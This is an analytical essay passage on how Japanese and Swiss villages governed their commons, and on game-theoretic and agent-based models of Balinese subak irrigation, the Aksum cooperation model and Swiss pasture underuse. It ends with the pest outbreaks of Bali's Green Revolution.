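Villagers could enter the open parts of the commons when they wished, sometimes with a wooden ticket as a permit. Rules limited the tools they could carry and the size of the sack they could fill. In the woods they had to take fallen branches first and could cut only certain kinds of tree below a certain thickness, using tools too weak for anything bigger. A guard can check a saw or a sack much more easily than what someone has cut over an afternoon.

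For scarcer products, or plants that had to ripen undisturbed, the village closed part of the land until a "mountain-opening" day set by the headman. In Hirano, each household sent one adult and at most one horse to the thatch reserve. Each kumi had its own zone, which changed every year so that no group always had the best ground, and the kumi chiefs made sure nobody started early. When the temple bell rang, everyone began cutting. Households kept what they cut over the next two days, apart from a small contribution to an emergency store.

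In Hirano, the cutters in each kumi collected winter fodder by advancing across their zone in a line, since swinging large sickles in all directions would have been dangerous. After the grass had dried, two people from each household tied it into equal bundles, and a lottery decided who got which. Nobody knew in advance which bundles would be theirs, so everyone had a reason to make them equally good.

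Villagers changed these arrangements when the land came under more pressure. Nagaike let households keep whatever fodder they cut until 1923, when it switched to equal shares because a growing number of horses had turned opening day into a race. Yamanaka kept no closed reserve until 1939 because it had enough rough land within reach, including the north slope of Mount Fuji, which it shared with ten other villages. That year, the government seized the slope and army exercises damaged it, so the village closed part of its own land to protect the fodder. Closing land made enforcement easier because anyone found there was breaking the rules, so guards did not have to inspect their loads. Like the winter rule in Törbel, it replaced a difficult measurement with something neighbours could see.

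### Patrols, sake and ostracism

In Hirano, young men patrolled the commons every day on horseback. Each served for a year and came from a family that could spare him and a horse. The post was quite prestigious. In Nagaike, all eligible men took turns patrolling. Yamanaka had no patrols and let anyone report an offence, perhaps because it was too poor to spare the labour.

A patrol that caught an offender took the harvest, the tools and the horse. The offender could usually recover the tools and the horse by apologising and handing over a bottle or two of sake (rice wine), which the patrol could drink. Most cases ended at this first stage. For a larger offence, or a poor apology, the head of the household, the kumi or the temple priest also had to apologise and offer more. Beyond that, the village could gradually cut off contact with the offender and finally banish them. These penalties are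 the graduated sanctions of Ostrom's fifth principle.

Breaking the rules was fairly normal. In the weeks before opening day, so many impatient households entered the reserves that the patrols collected more sake from them than they could drink. Some families sent attractive daughters to cut grass illegally, and guards might ignore the offence, sometimes in exchange for sex. A former guard in Hirano remembered finding thirty people in a closed reserve, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. This was really a protest against a bad decision, and the village imposed only a mild penalty, making them give money to the school.

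Yamanaka came closer to a general breakdown in the depression of the 1930s. Nearly every household was taking wood illegally, often at night, and nearly everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. According to McKean, the offenders still limited what they took, and she suspects that the rules had a wide margin of safety. The village could also fall back on the slope of Mount Fuji. These are plausible reasons why Yamanaka avoided a breakdown, but its self-restraint was never tested without another commons nearby.

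One dispute in the three villages ended in ostracism. A former headman cut fresh grass on a compulsory holiday, which did no harm to the land, and then refused to apologise because he thought the rules did not apply to someone of his rank. The village shunned his family for five or six years. Children threw stones at his children. When his house burned down, nobody helped, and people said that village officials had started the fire. Small first fines worked partly because everyone knew what might follow if they refused to pay.

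Villagers settled most offences among themselves and left no court record, so it is hard to tell how well they obeyed the rules in earlier centuries. Ostrom quotes McKean's 1986 remark that she had not yet found a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. The later chapter is more cautious and says that some commons were seriously degraded.

### What lords, courts and governments supplied

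Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance* quotes Netting's 1981 book *Balancing on an Alp*, which describes Törbel as having no resident aristocracy for at least seven centuries. But in the 14th century, five noble families living elsewhere held rights to land in Törbel, and the church collected dues there. Netting found no record of a quarrel between the village and any lord over the alp, and thinks that poor, remote mountain land was hard for outsiders to control or profit from. Villagers still relied on notaries to make their land deals binding. They also needed salt to cure cheese, and the canton had a monopoly on salt for part of the 16th century.

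Lords were more involved elsewhere. In Val d'Anniviers, another valley in Valais, Haller and colleagues report that nobles and the church long owned and managed the land. Villagers wrote down their rules soon after the canton adopted its own statutes in the 16th century, and the bishop approved them. In Uri, a large regional body authorized the written rules of many smaller bodies. Local elites often led the effort to escape feudal control and then took charge, but they still had to answer to the other members.

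A companion chapter, Haller, Gerber and colleagues' *Ostrom's legacy of robustness and the 'Swiss commons lab'*, therefore criticises Ostrom for presenting Törbel as if cooperation had simply appeared there, without struggles over power. This is a fair criticism of how she used the case, but it weakens her account of how the winter rule worked once the village had it less. The Swiss civil code now accepts common property. In an interview by Allheilig, *State recognition of commoners' organizations is extremely important*, Karina Liechti, a researcher on the Swiss project, calls such recognition extremely important and says that governments in many other countries deny collective property rights.

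The Japanese state was much more involved in village life. National land surveys in the late 16th century gave peasants secure rights to the fields they farmed, and by 1600 most villages owned large areas of uncultivated land or had permanent rights to use it. The Tokugawa rulers then registered each person in a particular village and tightly controlled movement, which made it easy to tell who belonged to each village. Their courts and magistrates settled disputes that local conciliation could not. As regional lords moved their vassals from the countryside into towns, villages gained more freedom to run their own affairs.

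The shogunate contributed most directly to enforcement through the *goningumi*, a group of five to ten households that answered collectively for taxes and for one another's offences. Villages had probably invented such groups before 1600, but the shogunate made them universal. If one member stole from the commons, the others could suffer for it, so they had a strong incentive to stop or report the thief. McKean calls the system fairly totalitarian and has little doubt that it helped villages enforce their rules.

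After the civil wars of the 16th century, Japanese lords needed timber for castles and towns and seized the best forests from the villages. When timber ran short, the lords appointed forest magistrates and often gave particular villages exclusive access in return for keeping others out. Villages learned some of their conservation methods from the lords. Lords and villages also used contracts to share timber proceeds up to fifty years ahead, and they would not have signed these without courts to enforce them.

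McKean concludes that outsiders did not have to impose the rules by force. This conclusion is well supported for the rules about thatch, fodder and tools, which villagers wrote and changed themselves. It is weaker for obedience to the rules, because a coercive state had already tied people to their villages and made neighbours liable for one another.

Sharing between villages went less well in Japan, and sometimes on the Swiss alpine pastures too. During the Tokugawa period, commons shared by several villages tended to give way to commons belonging to one village. The usual problem was conflict between villages with different needs, especially between poor mountain villages and richer ones lower down. Villages that shared land had no joint assembly of all their households, and in this respect they resemble rival states more than the households of one village do.

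### Who was left out

Closing a commons to outsiders protects both the pasture and the privileges of existing members. Netting stresses land scarcity as the reason Törbel excluded outsiders. *Common Property and Natural Resources in the Alps* argues that locals formed Swiss forest groups mainly to defend their rights against new residents. It adds that people who bought a farm in the Alps usually acquired its forest rights too. Törbel was stricter, and in Val d'Anniviers only families native to the village could use the common pastures and forests.

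In 1514, a group of people in Törbel without grazing rights collected 850 Bernese pounds and bought an alp about 70 kilometres away. Within fifty years, the alp too had become communal property.

In many Swiss regions, the *Hintersassen*, residents without full citizenship, had limited use of the commons or none. Their exclusion lasted in various forms for centuries, and membership is still restricted. In the five regions that Haller and colleagues studied, members now make up from about 8% of residents in Sarnen to 60% in Uri. Non-members can often lease grazing, and members' privileges are worth much less than they were.

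In some Japanese villages, more than half of the people had no rights to the commons, including tenants, household servants and outcastes. Some tenants could use the land through their landlord, however, and a few villages gave tenants full rights. When a village allowed a new branch household, it might offer only a partial share or bar its members from office. Wealth usually helped but did not guarantee access. In the village of Chiaraijima, only six of the ten richest families had rights to common land.

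Villages that kept their membership small found it easier to protect the land, so their success depended partly on denying its use to other people, who are not counted as users. Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, describes this exclusion from the members' point of view.

### Festivals and the temple bell

Religion was present in both systems, but it had a much smaller practical role than in Bali. Törbel owned a church, as well as a vineyard and a grain field that villagers worked together. The adult male citizens drank the wine at assemblies on St Stephen's Day and Corpus Christi. Villagers had to carry out duties such as supplying the priest with fuel before they could use the alp. These customs did not determine how many cows a household could send or which trees it could cut. Netting thinks they encouraged cooperation and a sense of unity, which is reasonable but difficult to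 test.

Some Swiss gatherings gave people a place to quarrel, such as Chur's *Schmähsonntag*, or "Sunday of abuse", and Uri's open-air assembly, the *Landsgemeinde*. Haller and colleagues interpret such gatherings as chances to challenge the social order, at least symbolically, with precautions against violence.

Hirano's temple bell was more directly useful, because everyone heard it at the same moment and nobody could honestly claim to have started early by mistake. But the headman chose the day according to the state of the plants, and another loud signal would presumably have worked as well. When McKean asked villagers about their rules, they always explained them as ways to protect the land or treat people fairly, never simply as tradition. In Bali, by contrast, the rites set some of the farming dates, and the water temples bring together farmers from many subaks who have no shared village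 assembly.

### The dangers and the harvest

These villages mostly managed harvests that could run out. Overharvesting also caused some of the dangers they faced, so one rule could address both problems. A limit on felling above Törbel preserved timber and kept trees on the slope to hold back snow and soil. In some other mountain forests, people banned all cutting because protection from avalanches and landslides mattered more to them than wood. The people who gave up the wood also lived below these forests, so the ban protected them.

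Cattle disease is more like Bali's pests, because one household's animal can infect everyone else's. Pooling the cows on the alp saved labour but also gave infections more chances to spread. Törbel's code of 1531 covered cattle disease, but Netting only lists it among the code's subjects and does not describe the measures or say how well they worked. The evidence on disease control is therefore far weaker than the evidence on counting cows.

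Japanese villagers deliberately burned their common grassland each spring to remove old growth and insects and leave a layer of ash as fertiliser. They cut nine-foot firebreaks beforehand, watched the fire and put out any flames that jumped across. Every household had to help, and the village recorded who turned up. This is the nearest thing in either system to a hazardous technology, but the villagers lit the fire together for a shared benefit, so no household could get ahead of the others by burning carelessly.

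From the 16th to the 18th century, industries that needed a lot of fuel thinned the Swiss forests. Felling near mountain rivers led to more landslides and more flooding in the plains, where townspeople had no vote in the mountain village assemblies. Cantons passed many forest laws from the late 1830s but failed to stop the overfelling. After further severe floods in 1868, the constitution of 1874 gave the federal government powers over forests in the high mountains, and a law of 1902 extended federal control to all woodland.

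The floods don't prove that common ownership had failed, because many forests were open to anyone or belonged to lords and towns. Foresters and water engineers who wanted stricter laws also had reason to blame local habits. Still, villagers had more to gain from protecting the slope above their own houses than from protecting a distant town, and in Switzerland the national government eventually took responsibility for the people downstream.

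## Game theory and agent-based models of commons

Field records show that Balinese farmers often plant together and that some upstream farmers worry about pests, but the records can't show whether that worry alone would make farmers share water. To find out, researchers have modeled what farmers with these incentives would do, first in computer simulations and later in a simple game.

### Two farmers on one canal

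In Lansing and Miller's game, two rice farmers, one upstream of the other, each plant on one of two dates, A or B. The river has enough water for only one of them at a time, and the upstream farmer takes water first.

A full harvest counts as 1. If the farmers plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses a fraction d of the crop to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a fraction p. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the upstream farmer's harvest first.

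| | Downstream farmer plants on A | Downstream farmer plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream farmer plants on A** | 1, 1 − d | 1 − p, 1 − p |
| **Upstream farmer plants on B** | 1 − p, 1 − p | 1, 1 − d |

The upstream farmer never runs short of water, so he always prefers to plant on the same date as the downstream farmer and avoid pests. The downstream farmer is willing to do so only if the loss from pests (p) would be at least as large as the loss from water shortage (d). When p is at least d, planting together is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither farmer would gain by changing dates alone.

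When the loss from pests, p, is smaller than the loss from water shortage, d, the upstream farmer wants to plant on the same date as the downstream farmer, who wants to plant on a different one. If both plan to plant on date A, the downstream farmer gains by moving to B, and the upstream farmer then gains by following. The only equilibrium is for each to pick a date at random, with equal chances. They then plant together half the time, and their combined harvest averages 2 − d/2 − p. Always planting together would give them 2 − d, which is higher whenever p exceeds d/2, because pests harm both farmers and the shortage harms only one.

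Suppose that d is 0.6 and p is 0.4. Planting together yields 1 upstream and 0.4 downstream, a total of 1.4. Random planting yields an average of 0.8 upstream and 0.5 downstream, a total of 1.3. The pair would grow more rice by planting together, but the downstream farmer can raise their own harvest from 0.4 to 0.6 by switching dates, so the arrangement won't last.

If the pests get worse, so that p rises to 0.7, planting together is stable because the downstream farmer would get only 0.3 by switching dates. If the farmers do plant together, the worse pests have raised their total harvest from 1.3 to 1.4, but the downstream farmer gets 0.4 instead of an average of 0.5. The farmers also have more to lose if they fail to agree, because random planting would now yield a total of only 1.0.

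The upstream farmer can also persuade a reluctant neighbour to plant at the same time by leaving some water. If p is again 0.4 and the upstream farmer bears a third of the water loss (0.2 out of 0.6), planting together yields 0.8 upstream and 0.6 downstream. The downstream farmer would also get 0.6 by switching dates, so has nothing to gain from switching. However, the upstream farmer already averaged 0.8 from random planting, so the whole benefit goes to the neighbour. If p were 0.5, the upstream farmer would need to bear only a sixth of the loss, and both would benefit, with 0.9 upstream and 0.5 downstream instead of 0.75 and 0.45.

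Lansing and Miller conclude that some split of the loss makes both farmers willing to plant together whenever p is between d/2 and d. That is true if the alternative is always planting on different dates. If the alternative is random planting, p must be more than two-thirds of d for a split to benefit the upstream farmer and also give the downstream farmer no reason to break it. Below that, they could still agree on a split that benefits both, but the downstream farmer would do better by breaking it when the time came to plant. To make the agreement hold, they would need a penalty or the prospect of dealing with each other for years. The subak heads whom Lorenzen met had that prospect, since they lent each other water and remembered who had abused the favour.

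When p is below d/2, the farmers together do best by planting on different dates, but only the upstream farmer gains by breaking an agreement to do so. This is roughly the situation in dry north Bali, where subaks asked kings for written timetables.

In their 2017 paper, Lansing and colleagues restate the game but get part of it wrong. They write that whenever p exceeds d/2, both farmers harvest more by cooperating, so cooperating is then in each farmer's own interest. But in the first example above, p is 0.4 and d/2 is 0.3, and the downstream farmer still gets less from planting together (0.4) than from random planting (0.5). Only the total harvest is sure to rise once p exceeds d/2. The paper also presents the upstream farmer as the one who needs a reason to synchronise. In the game, the upstream farmer wants to synchronise whenever there are any pests, and a serious pest threat is a reason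 to give up water to get it.

When p is at least d, the farmers still have to settle on a date, because A and B are equally good and neither farmer can be sure which the other will choose. Lansing and Miller suggest that the water temples solve this problem. A decision at a public meeting makes the date common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Nobody then gains by planting on the other date, which is why Lansing and Miller think the temples need no power of enforcement. The game doesn't explain why the public signal should be religious, since a notice nailed to a tree could also make the date common knowledge.

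Each farmer in the game represents a whole subak. Lansing and Miller think a subak can act as a single player because its members have known each other for a long time and it penalizes those who ignore group decisions. These internal penalties are therefore part of the reason subaks can do without enforcement between them.

In Ostrom's two-herder game, each herder earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. An agreement to hold back is therefore not enough, which is why Alpine villages counted cows and fined their owners. Balinese farmers who have enough reason to fear pests mainly need to agree on when to plant. A shared danger, including one from AI, could resemble either game, and a remedy for one may be useless for the other.

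### A simulation of 172 subaks

A game with two farmers and two planting dates cannot represent a river where each subak has several neighbours and one subak's water use affects many others. Janssen (2005), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, notes that traditional game theory usually deals with a few players who reason very well under fixed rules. Agent-based models let researchers study many decision-makers who reason less well and interact mainly with their neighbours.

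According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer began working together in 1987, using computers to calculate the effects of different ways of managing crops. Their model, published in 1993, covers 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers. It uses seasonal rainfall, groundwater and the amounts that other subaks divert to calculate how much water reaches each subak. It also calculates how rice or vegetables grow, and how pests multiply and migrate between fields.

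The simulated subaks choose their cropping patterns by imitation, without planning ahead. At the end of each year, each subak compares its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any did better, copies the best one's cropping pattern for the following year. This continues until no subak has a neighbour worth copying.

Lansing and Kremer ran the simulation hundreds of times. With realistic settings, the cropping patterns settled within ten simulated years and coincided with those that farmers followed under the water temples. Lansing and Miller report a correlation of about 0.90 between predicted and actual yields over two harvests in 1989, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is good evidence that the program models water, pests and crop growth realistically. It is weaker evidence about how farmers make decisions, because the same cropping pattern would have produced the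 same yields if farmers had adopted it by obeying a priest or a king.

Lansing and Miller then varied the level of pest damage in the model while keeping rainfall and rice variety the same. They started each run with random planting dates. When pests did little damage, only a few neighboring subaks coordinated. At the level of damage then typical of Bali, large blocks of subaks along the tributaries planted together. Raising the damage further changed the pattern only slightly, because the subaks had already made most of the possible gains. As coordination spread, harvests became nearly equal, and the average rose above what any single subak had harvested before.

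The simulation runs agree with the game, in which planting together becomes stable once pest damage is severe enough. Lansing and Miller treat the runs as a test of the game, and the simulation was built first, but Lansing helped build both models around the same two dangers, water shortage and pests. The agreement therefore mainly shows that the game's result still holds with many subaks and a realistic landscape.

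Janssen also reports a comparison of scales of coordination, from the single farmer to central control. Rice production was highest when the subaks coordinated at the level of the water temples. In *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, Galesic presents the 1993 paper as a success of bottom-up organisation. This is fair as a description of the copying rule, which leads to good schedules without a planner. But the comparison of scales is weaker evidence against central authority than it looks. It concerns how large an area should follow one schedule, and a ministry that knew the answer could order the same blocks. The program can't show whether a ministry would know the answer or whether farmers would obey its orders.

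### Ten thousand farms on a grid

The 2017 paper has a much simpler model, with farms on a square grid of 100 by 100. Each farm follows one of four irrigation schedules, which it starts with at random. Its harvest, H, is

H = 5 − a/(0.1 + N) − b × W

N is the fraction of farms within two squares that follow the same schedule, and W is the fraction of all farms on the grid that follow it. The first loss comes from pests and shrinks as more neighbours plant together. The second comes from water shortage and grows as more farms need water at once. The modellers choose a and b, which set how much harm pests and shortages do.

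In one published run, the pest parameter a is 0.5 and the water parameter b is 9.6. At the random start, about a quarter of a farm's neighbours and a quarter of the whole grid share its schedule. The farm loses about 1.4 to pests and 2.4 to water shortage, leaving a harvest of 1.2. If all its neighbours join its schedule while the four schedules remain equally common across the grid, the pest loss falls to about 0.5 and the harvest rises to 2.1. If the whole grid adopts one schedule, the water loss alone is 9.6, more than the entire crop. Farms therefore do best when they share a schedule with their neighbours but schedules vary across the grid.

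After each irrigation cycle, the program gives every farm the schedule of whichever of its four nearest neighbours had the best harvest. It also changes a small fraction of schedules at random, to represent farmers who don't conform. Patches of farms on the same schedule form quickly, and the pattern after ten cycles (five years at two crops a year) is much the same as after 400.

Lansing and colleagues tried three other rules. Farms that copied the majority of their neighbours raised their harvests about as quickly as farms that copied the best. Copying a random neighbour gave worse harvests, and copying the minority brought no improvement. The majority rule works even though farms following it ignore everyone's harvests, so the model gives no particular reason to think that Balinese farmers learn by comparing yields instead of following custom.

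The final pattern depends on the balance between damage from pests (a) and damage from water shortage (b). If shortages do almost no harm, every farm ends up on the same schedule. If b is more than about 20 times a, the grid breaks up into many small patches. Between these extremes, the grid divides into four large blocks, but only after thousands of cycles.

Near the boundary, where b is about 20 times a, the patches range from many small ones to a few very large ones. Their sizes follow a power law, so each time the size doubles, the number of patches above that size falls by the same factor. With an exponent of 1, for example, the number halves. The ratio of 20 has no special meaning for Bali, since it depends on the 0.1 in the harvest formula. Changing 0.1 to 0.2 moves the boundary to a ratio of about 14, and changing it to 0.05 moves the boundary to about 24.

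Lansing and colleagues compared this pattern with satellite images of six rice-growing regions, chosen at random from those without cloud cover. They classified the fields as growing, ready for harvest, flooded or drained, and measured the patches in 13 observations. In Gianyar, the exponent was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.07, and the model's patches near the boundary had almost the same distribution. In both the images and the model, nearby fields were more likely to be at the same stage, and this similarity declined slowly with distance.

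The likeness is striking, but the grid has no upstream or downstream. Every farm on a given schedule has the same water loss, wherever it is. The model leaves out the conflict of interest that made the two-farmer game worth studying, so it can't explain why a farmer with first claim on the water would share it.

The modellers also had to put the grid near the boundary themselves, by choosing values of a and b that stay fixed throughout a run. Lansing and colleagues describe the process as self-organised, which is true of how the farms form patches but not of the ratio of a to b. The evidence that Bali has the right ratio is that the model reproduces the satellite images when it uses that ratio. Separate field measurements of pest and water losses would be a much stronger test.

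The mosaic of patches is also not quite the best arrangement under the model's own formula. Four large, equal blocks would cause the same water loss but put fewer farms along the edges, where pests do more harm. Lansing and colleagues say that harvests at the boundary approach Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Their claim is reasonable as an approximation.

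Neither simulation contains a temple, a calendar or a meeting. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that their grid doesn't need these, but they expect that in real life such institutions help farmers adapt when conditions change. A meeting, for instance, could spare farmers several seasons of poor harvests spent finding a good schedule by trial and error. The models suggest how temples might be useful, but they are not evidence that ritual is necessary.

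### A similar pattern from the physics of magnets

*Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Gandica, Lansing and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that produces a similar pattern without any farmers who compare harvests. It adapts the Potts model, which physicists use to study how neighbouring parts of a magnet line up. Each square on a grid is in one of four states, representing the stages of the rice crop, and each arrangement of the grid has an energy. The energy falls for every pair of adjacent squares in the same state, which represents pest control. It rises by a much smaller amount for every pair in the same state anywhere on the grid, which represents competition for water.

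The computer makes random changes, favouring those that lower the energy. A setting called temperature determines how often it accepts changes that raise the energy. Gandica and colleagues compare accepting such changes to subaks occasionally making "non-rational" decisions. The grid goes from orderly to disordered as the temperature rises.

At the critical temperature between the two, the model's patch sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.04. The exponent was 1.87 in the pooled satellite data, with an error of 0.02, and ranged from 1.76 to 2.19 across the separate regions. These exponents are about one higher than those in the 2017 paper because they describe the number of patches of a given size, not the number above that size. The model's exponent only roughly matches the pooled figure but is well within the regional range.

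Copying a successful neighbour and flipping squares at random under an energy rule are quite different processes, but they produce nearly the same map. We can't tell from the satellite images which is closer to how farmers decide. In both models, matching brings a local benefit but does wider harm when everybody matches, and the images may count as some support for that.

Even this support is limited, because power laws arise for many reasons. Lansing and colleagues give the example of wild vegetation patches in dry regions, but answer that rice patches differ because their crops vary in age according to the schedules farmers choose. This shows that people's decisions create the patches, but the sizes could still have another cause. Subaks vary greatly in area, so if the farmers within each subak planted together and ignored all other subaks, satellite images would still show patches of very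 different sizes. Comparing patch edges with subak boundaries would help separate the two explanations.

### Objections to the Bali models

Lansing, an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in an article by the institute that in repeated runs it was "almost impossible not to grow" a network like that of the water temples. Janssen (2007) re-examined the original Lansing–Kremer model in *Coordination in Irrigation Systems* and found the result less certain, because the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to pest behaviour and to how the subaks made decisions.

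The sensitivity to pests is expected, since the theory implies that farmers won't coordinate if pests are harmless. The sensitivity to decision rules is a bigger problem, because real subaks choose their schedules after long discussions, and copying the best of four neighbours is only a convenient substitute. Janssen's earlier chapter explains that this kind of choice is hard to avoid because modellers who give up the perfectly rational, selfish decision-maker of standard economics have many possible replacements and no agreed way to pick one.

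Other researchers can at least check the calculations, because Janssen (2014) released a new version of the program that anyone can run, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system*. Janssen later corrected some bugs with the help of the philosopher Marshall Abrams.

A separate group, Okura, Budiasa and colleagues (2018), modelled the Saba watershed, also in Bali, in *An Application of Agent-based Model for Water Allocation Among the Irrigation Districts*. They simulated subaks whose conditions for using water were all alike and subaks whose conditions differed. In their study area, the upstream subak affected everyone else's water use, but nobody interrupted its own. The mixed groups had more cropping schedules and more erratic water use. Okura and colleagues propose allowing extra time for water use where some members depend on such conditions. Their results suggest that the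 original copying rule works best when a schedule that suits one subak also suits its neighbour.

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich argued in 1999 that the Lansing–Kremer simulation left out Bali's politics and colonial history, and so made the temples look like a product of nature. The program contains no kings, taxes or landlords, so any coordination among its subaks happens without a ruler. The simulation shows that farmers could manage without a ruler under certain conditions, but only historical research can establish whether those conditions existed.

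The other main objection, for which *The Balinese Subak* cites Falvo (2000), is that Lansing ascribed functions to the subak in retrospect, above all pest control. This is a fair warning, because a model can show that joint planting would starve pests without showing that anyone set up the temples for that purpose. Lansing and Miller have some historical evidence that pests are an old worry. Balinese palm-leaf manuscripts mention rice pests, and both Balinese and Dutch colonial sources describe devastating plagues of rats. These sources don't establish that joint planting was the traditional answer. The pest outbreaks after the government's rice programme of the 1970s are a better test, since they happened in real fields rather than in a model.

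### Twenty rules or three equations

A model of Aksum, an ancient kingdom in what is now northern Ethiopia and Eritrea, shows that more realistic detail doesn't necessarily make a simulation better evidence. In 2025, Riccardo Vasellini and colleagues simulated people who moved around a reconstruction of Aksum's landscape, gathered food and had children. Some of those near 698 known settlement sites took part in a common effort to improve the land, in which cooperators gave a tenth of their food and defectors gave nothing. Large enough donations made the surrounding land more fertile for a while.

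The population peaked at about 3,200 with the common effort switched on and 2,400 without it, then settled at roughly 2,100 in both cases. Increasing the donations to half of each cooperator's food raised the peak but hardly changed the final level.

Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone (2026), in *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons*, replaced about twenty rules with three equations. Let A be the number of cooperators, B the number of defectors and K the population that the land can support. In each generation,

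new A = 2.860 × A × (1 − (A + B)/K)

new B = 2.995 × B × (1 − (A + B)/K)

Cooperators multiply slightly more slowly because of what they give away. The third equation governs K, which gradually rises while at least half of the people cooperate and otherwise falls back to its natural level.

The bracket is the same for both groups, so crowding and poor soil affect them equally. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks by about 4.5% every generation, whatever happens to the land. It starts at about 63 to 1 and falls below 1 to 1 after 90 generations. From then on, the land loses its extra fertility. More fertile land makes the boom bigger but can't prolong it.

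The equations reproduce the larger peak and the return to the same final level, although Vasellini and colleagues did not fit any of the numbers to the simulation. However, cooperators die out in the equations, while about 40% of people remain cooperators in the simulation, partly because children sometimes don't inherit their parents' strategy.

The collapse of cooperation follows from the model's assumptions, rather than from evidence about Aksum: defectors always have more children, and nobody can punish them, exclude them or change the rules. Vasellini and colleagues point out that scholars disagree about whether environmental damage contributed much to the kingdom's decline. They suggest that coercive authorities or ritual leaders could have sustained cooperation, but neither version of the model includes them, so this remains a guess.

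The Bali models assume that a subak usually improves its own harvest by joining its neighbours' schedule, so cooperation spreads as subaks copy successful ones. In the Aksum model, those who give nothing do best, so copying success spreads free-riding instead.

Groups facing the second situation may still escape it if they can make rules. Janssen describes a model, built with Ostrom, in which users could come to trust one another. When they did, they accepted a proposed limit on their use of the resource because they expected most of the others to obey it. This model is much closer to Ostrom's account of real commons than one with fixed cooperators and defectors. But its result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people acquire trust.

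### Swiss pastures with too few cows

In the Swiss Alps, the problem is now often underuse, the decline of a commons because too few people use and maintain it. *Adapting Governance Incentives to Avoid Common Pool Resource Underuse* (Baur and Nax, 2018) presents a game in which a farmer decides how many animals to send to the common summer pasture and how much of the required upkeep to do, with a fine for too little upkeep.

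When there are too few animals on the pasture, another farmer's cows make it more productive, which is the reverse of Hardin's problem. But each farmer is tempted to let others supply the animals, and Baur and Nax expect farmers to send fewer when the rest of the group sends more. They expect farmers to send more when others do more upkeep, because upkeep makes the pasture more attractive.

In Törbel, a stiffer fine for sending extra cows gave households a reason to send fewer, which was what the village wanted. But in Baur and Nax's model, the effect of a stiffer fine for neglecting upkeep depends on what farmers can earn elsewhere. Those with few other ways to earn money do the work, and may send as many animals as before or more. Those with well-paid jobs elsewhere avoid the fine by sending fewer animals. Requiring more work can also lead farmers to send fewer animals, because the hours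 they owe increase with the number they send. A group that members can easily leave may therefore shrink if it raises its penalties.

Baur and Nax compared their predictions with data on 85 farmers in seven groups. On average, the farmers could earn about 2.2 times as much per hour off the farm as on it. Even so, about 57% did more upkeep than the rules required, and only 8% did less. This is hard to explain if farmers are purely selfish and work just enough to avoid the fine.

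The results for the number of animals fit the model better. Farmers who had more agricultural income or farmed their land more intensively sent a larger share of their animals to the pasture. Among the 27 farmers in leading positions, however, those with more agricultural income sent a smaller share, although the evidence for this was weaker. The basic statistical model explained only about 17% of the differences between farmers.

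The data are less informative about the rules. Six of the seven groups required eight hours of work per unit of summer livestock and the other required ten, so the effect of the extra two hours is hard to separate from anything else unusual about that group. Baur and Nax did not test their predictions about federal subsidies, which were 370 francs per unit for the animals' owners and 400 for the summer farm or cooperative. In the model, subsidies generally attract more animals, but they could have the opposite effect on very poor pasture, where farmers might prefer to keep their herds small and avoid the work.

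*Analyzing and Modeling the Use of Common Property Pastures in Grindelwald, Switzerland* (Baur 2014), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, used a different kind of simulation. It linked social and ecological changes in a single mountain community under several possible futures. In the simulations, forest was likely to keep spreading over the pastures, at a pace that depended on the scenario. Baur also found that the local groups had changed some of their rules in response to underuse, and that strong local demand and good prices for alpine cheese were central to keeping the pastures in use. Villagers have much less control over wages and cheese prices than over their own rules.

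None of these models represents an iriai forest. Baur and Nax cite a paper by Miyanaga and Shimada that draws on Japanese village landscapes to explain underuse, but it offers a conceptual framework rather than a game or simulation. The case for the Japanese rules therefore rests mainly on historical records and McKean's interviews. But Hirano's lottery for bundles of winter fodder is simple enough to analyse by hand. If forty households each draw one bundle, someone who makes a bundle too large has only a one in forty chance of getting it. Each household's expected share is the same whether or not the bundles are equal, so the village doesn't need to weigh them.

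## Histories of breakdown

The models of Balinese irrigation predict that harvests will fall where pests are severe if farmers stop planting together. In the 1970s, a government programme made many Balinese farmers stop. Their harvests did eventually fall, although scholars still disagree about why.

### Bali's Green Revolution

The Green Revolution spread high-yielding crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides through Asia from the 1960s. Consultants from the Asian Development Bank advised the government to adopt the new rice in Bali. Lansing and Miller report that the law then required farmers to grow two or three crops of it a year, and that by 1977 the new rice covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. According to the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), farmers could buy subsidised fertiliser and pesticides.

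Farmers who had to replant as soon as possible could no longer leave their fields fallow at the same time between rice crops, and they also gave up their agreed irrigation schedules.

Harvests improved at first, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD. A year or two later, local officials began to report "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Planners dismissed these reports as coincidence and urged farmers to use more pesticide. The pests and water shortages then got worse. The case draws on a book by Lansing and the geneticist Murray Cox, so it isn't independent support for Lansing's view.

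The brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice, did great damage until farmers switched to IR36, a resistant variety. But tungro, a viral disease that stunts rice and turns its leaves yellow-orange, soon overwhelmed IR36. Farmers then planted PB 50, which reduced the tungro but was vulnerable to the fungus *Helminthosporium oryzae*.

The switch from planthoppers to tungro makes sense because a different insect, the green leafhopper, carries the virus. *Rice Tungro Disease Transmitted by the Green Leafhopper* (Suzuki, Astika and colleagues, 1992), based on fieldwork in Bali, lists IR36 among the varieties susceptible to the leafhopper. The new rice, though well protected against planthoppers, was therefore poorly protected against the insect that spreads tungro.

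Lansing and Miller date the worst losses to 1982–85, when some areas lost nearly their whole crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests. According to IWMI, production plummeted earlier, around the mid-1970s.

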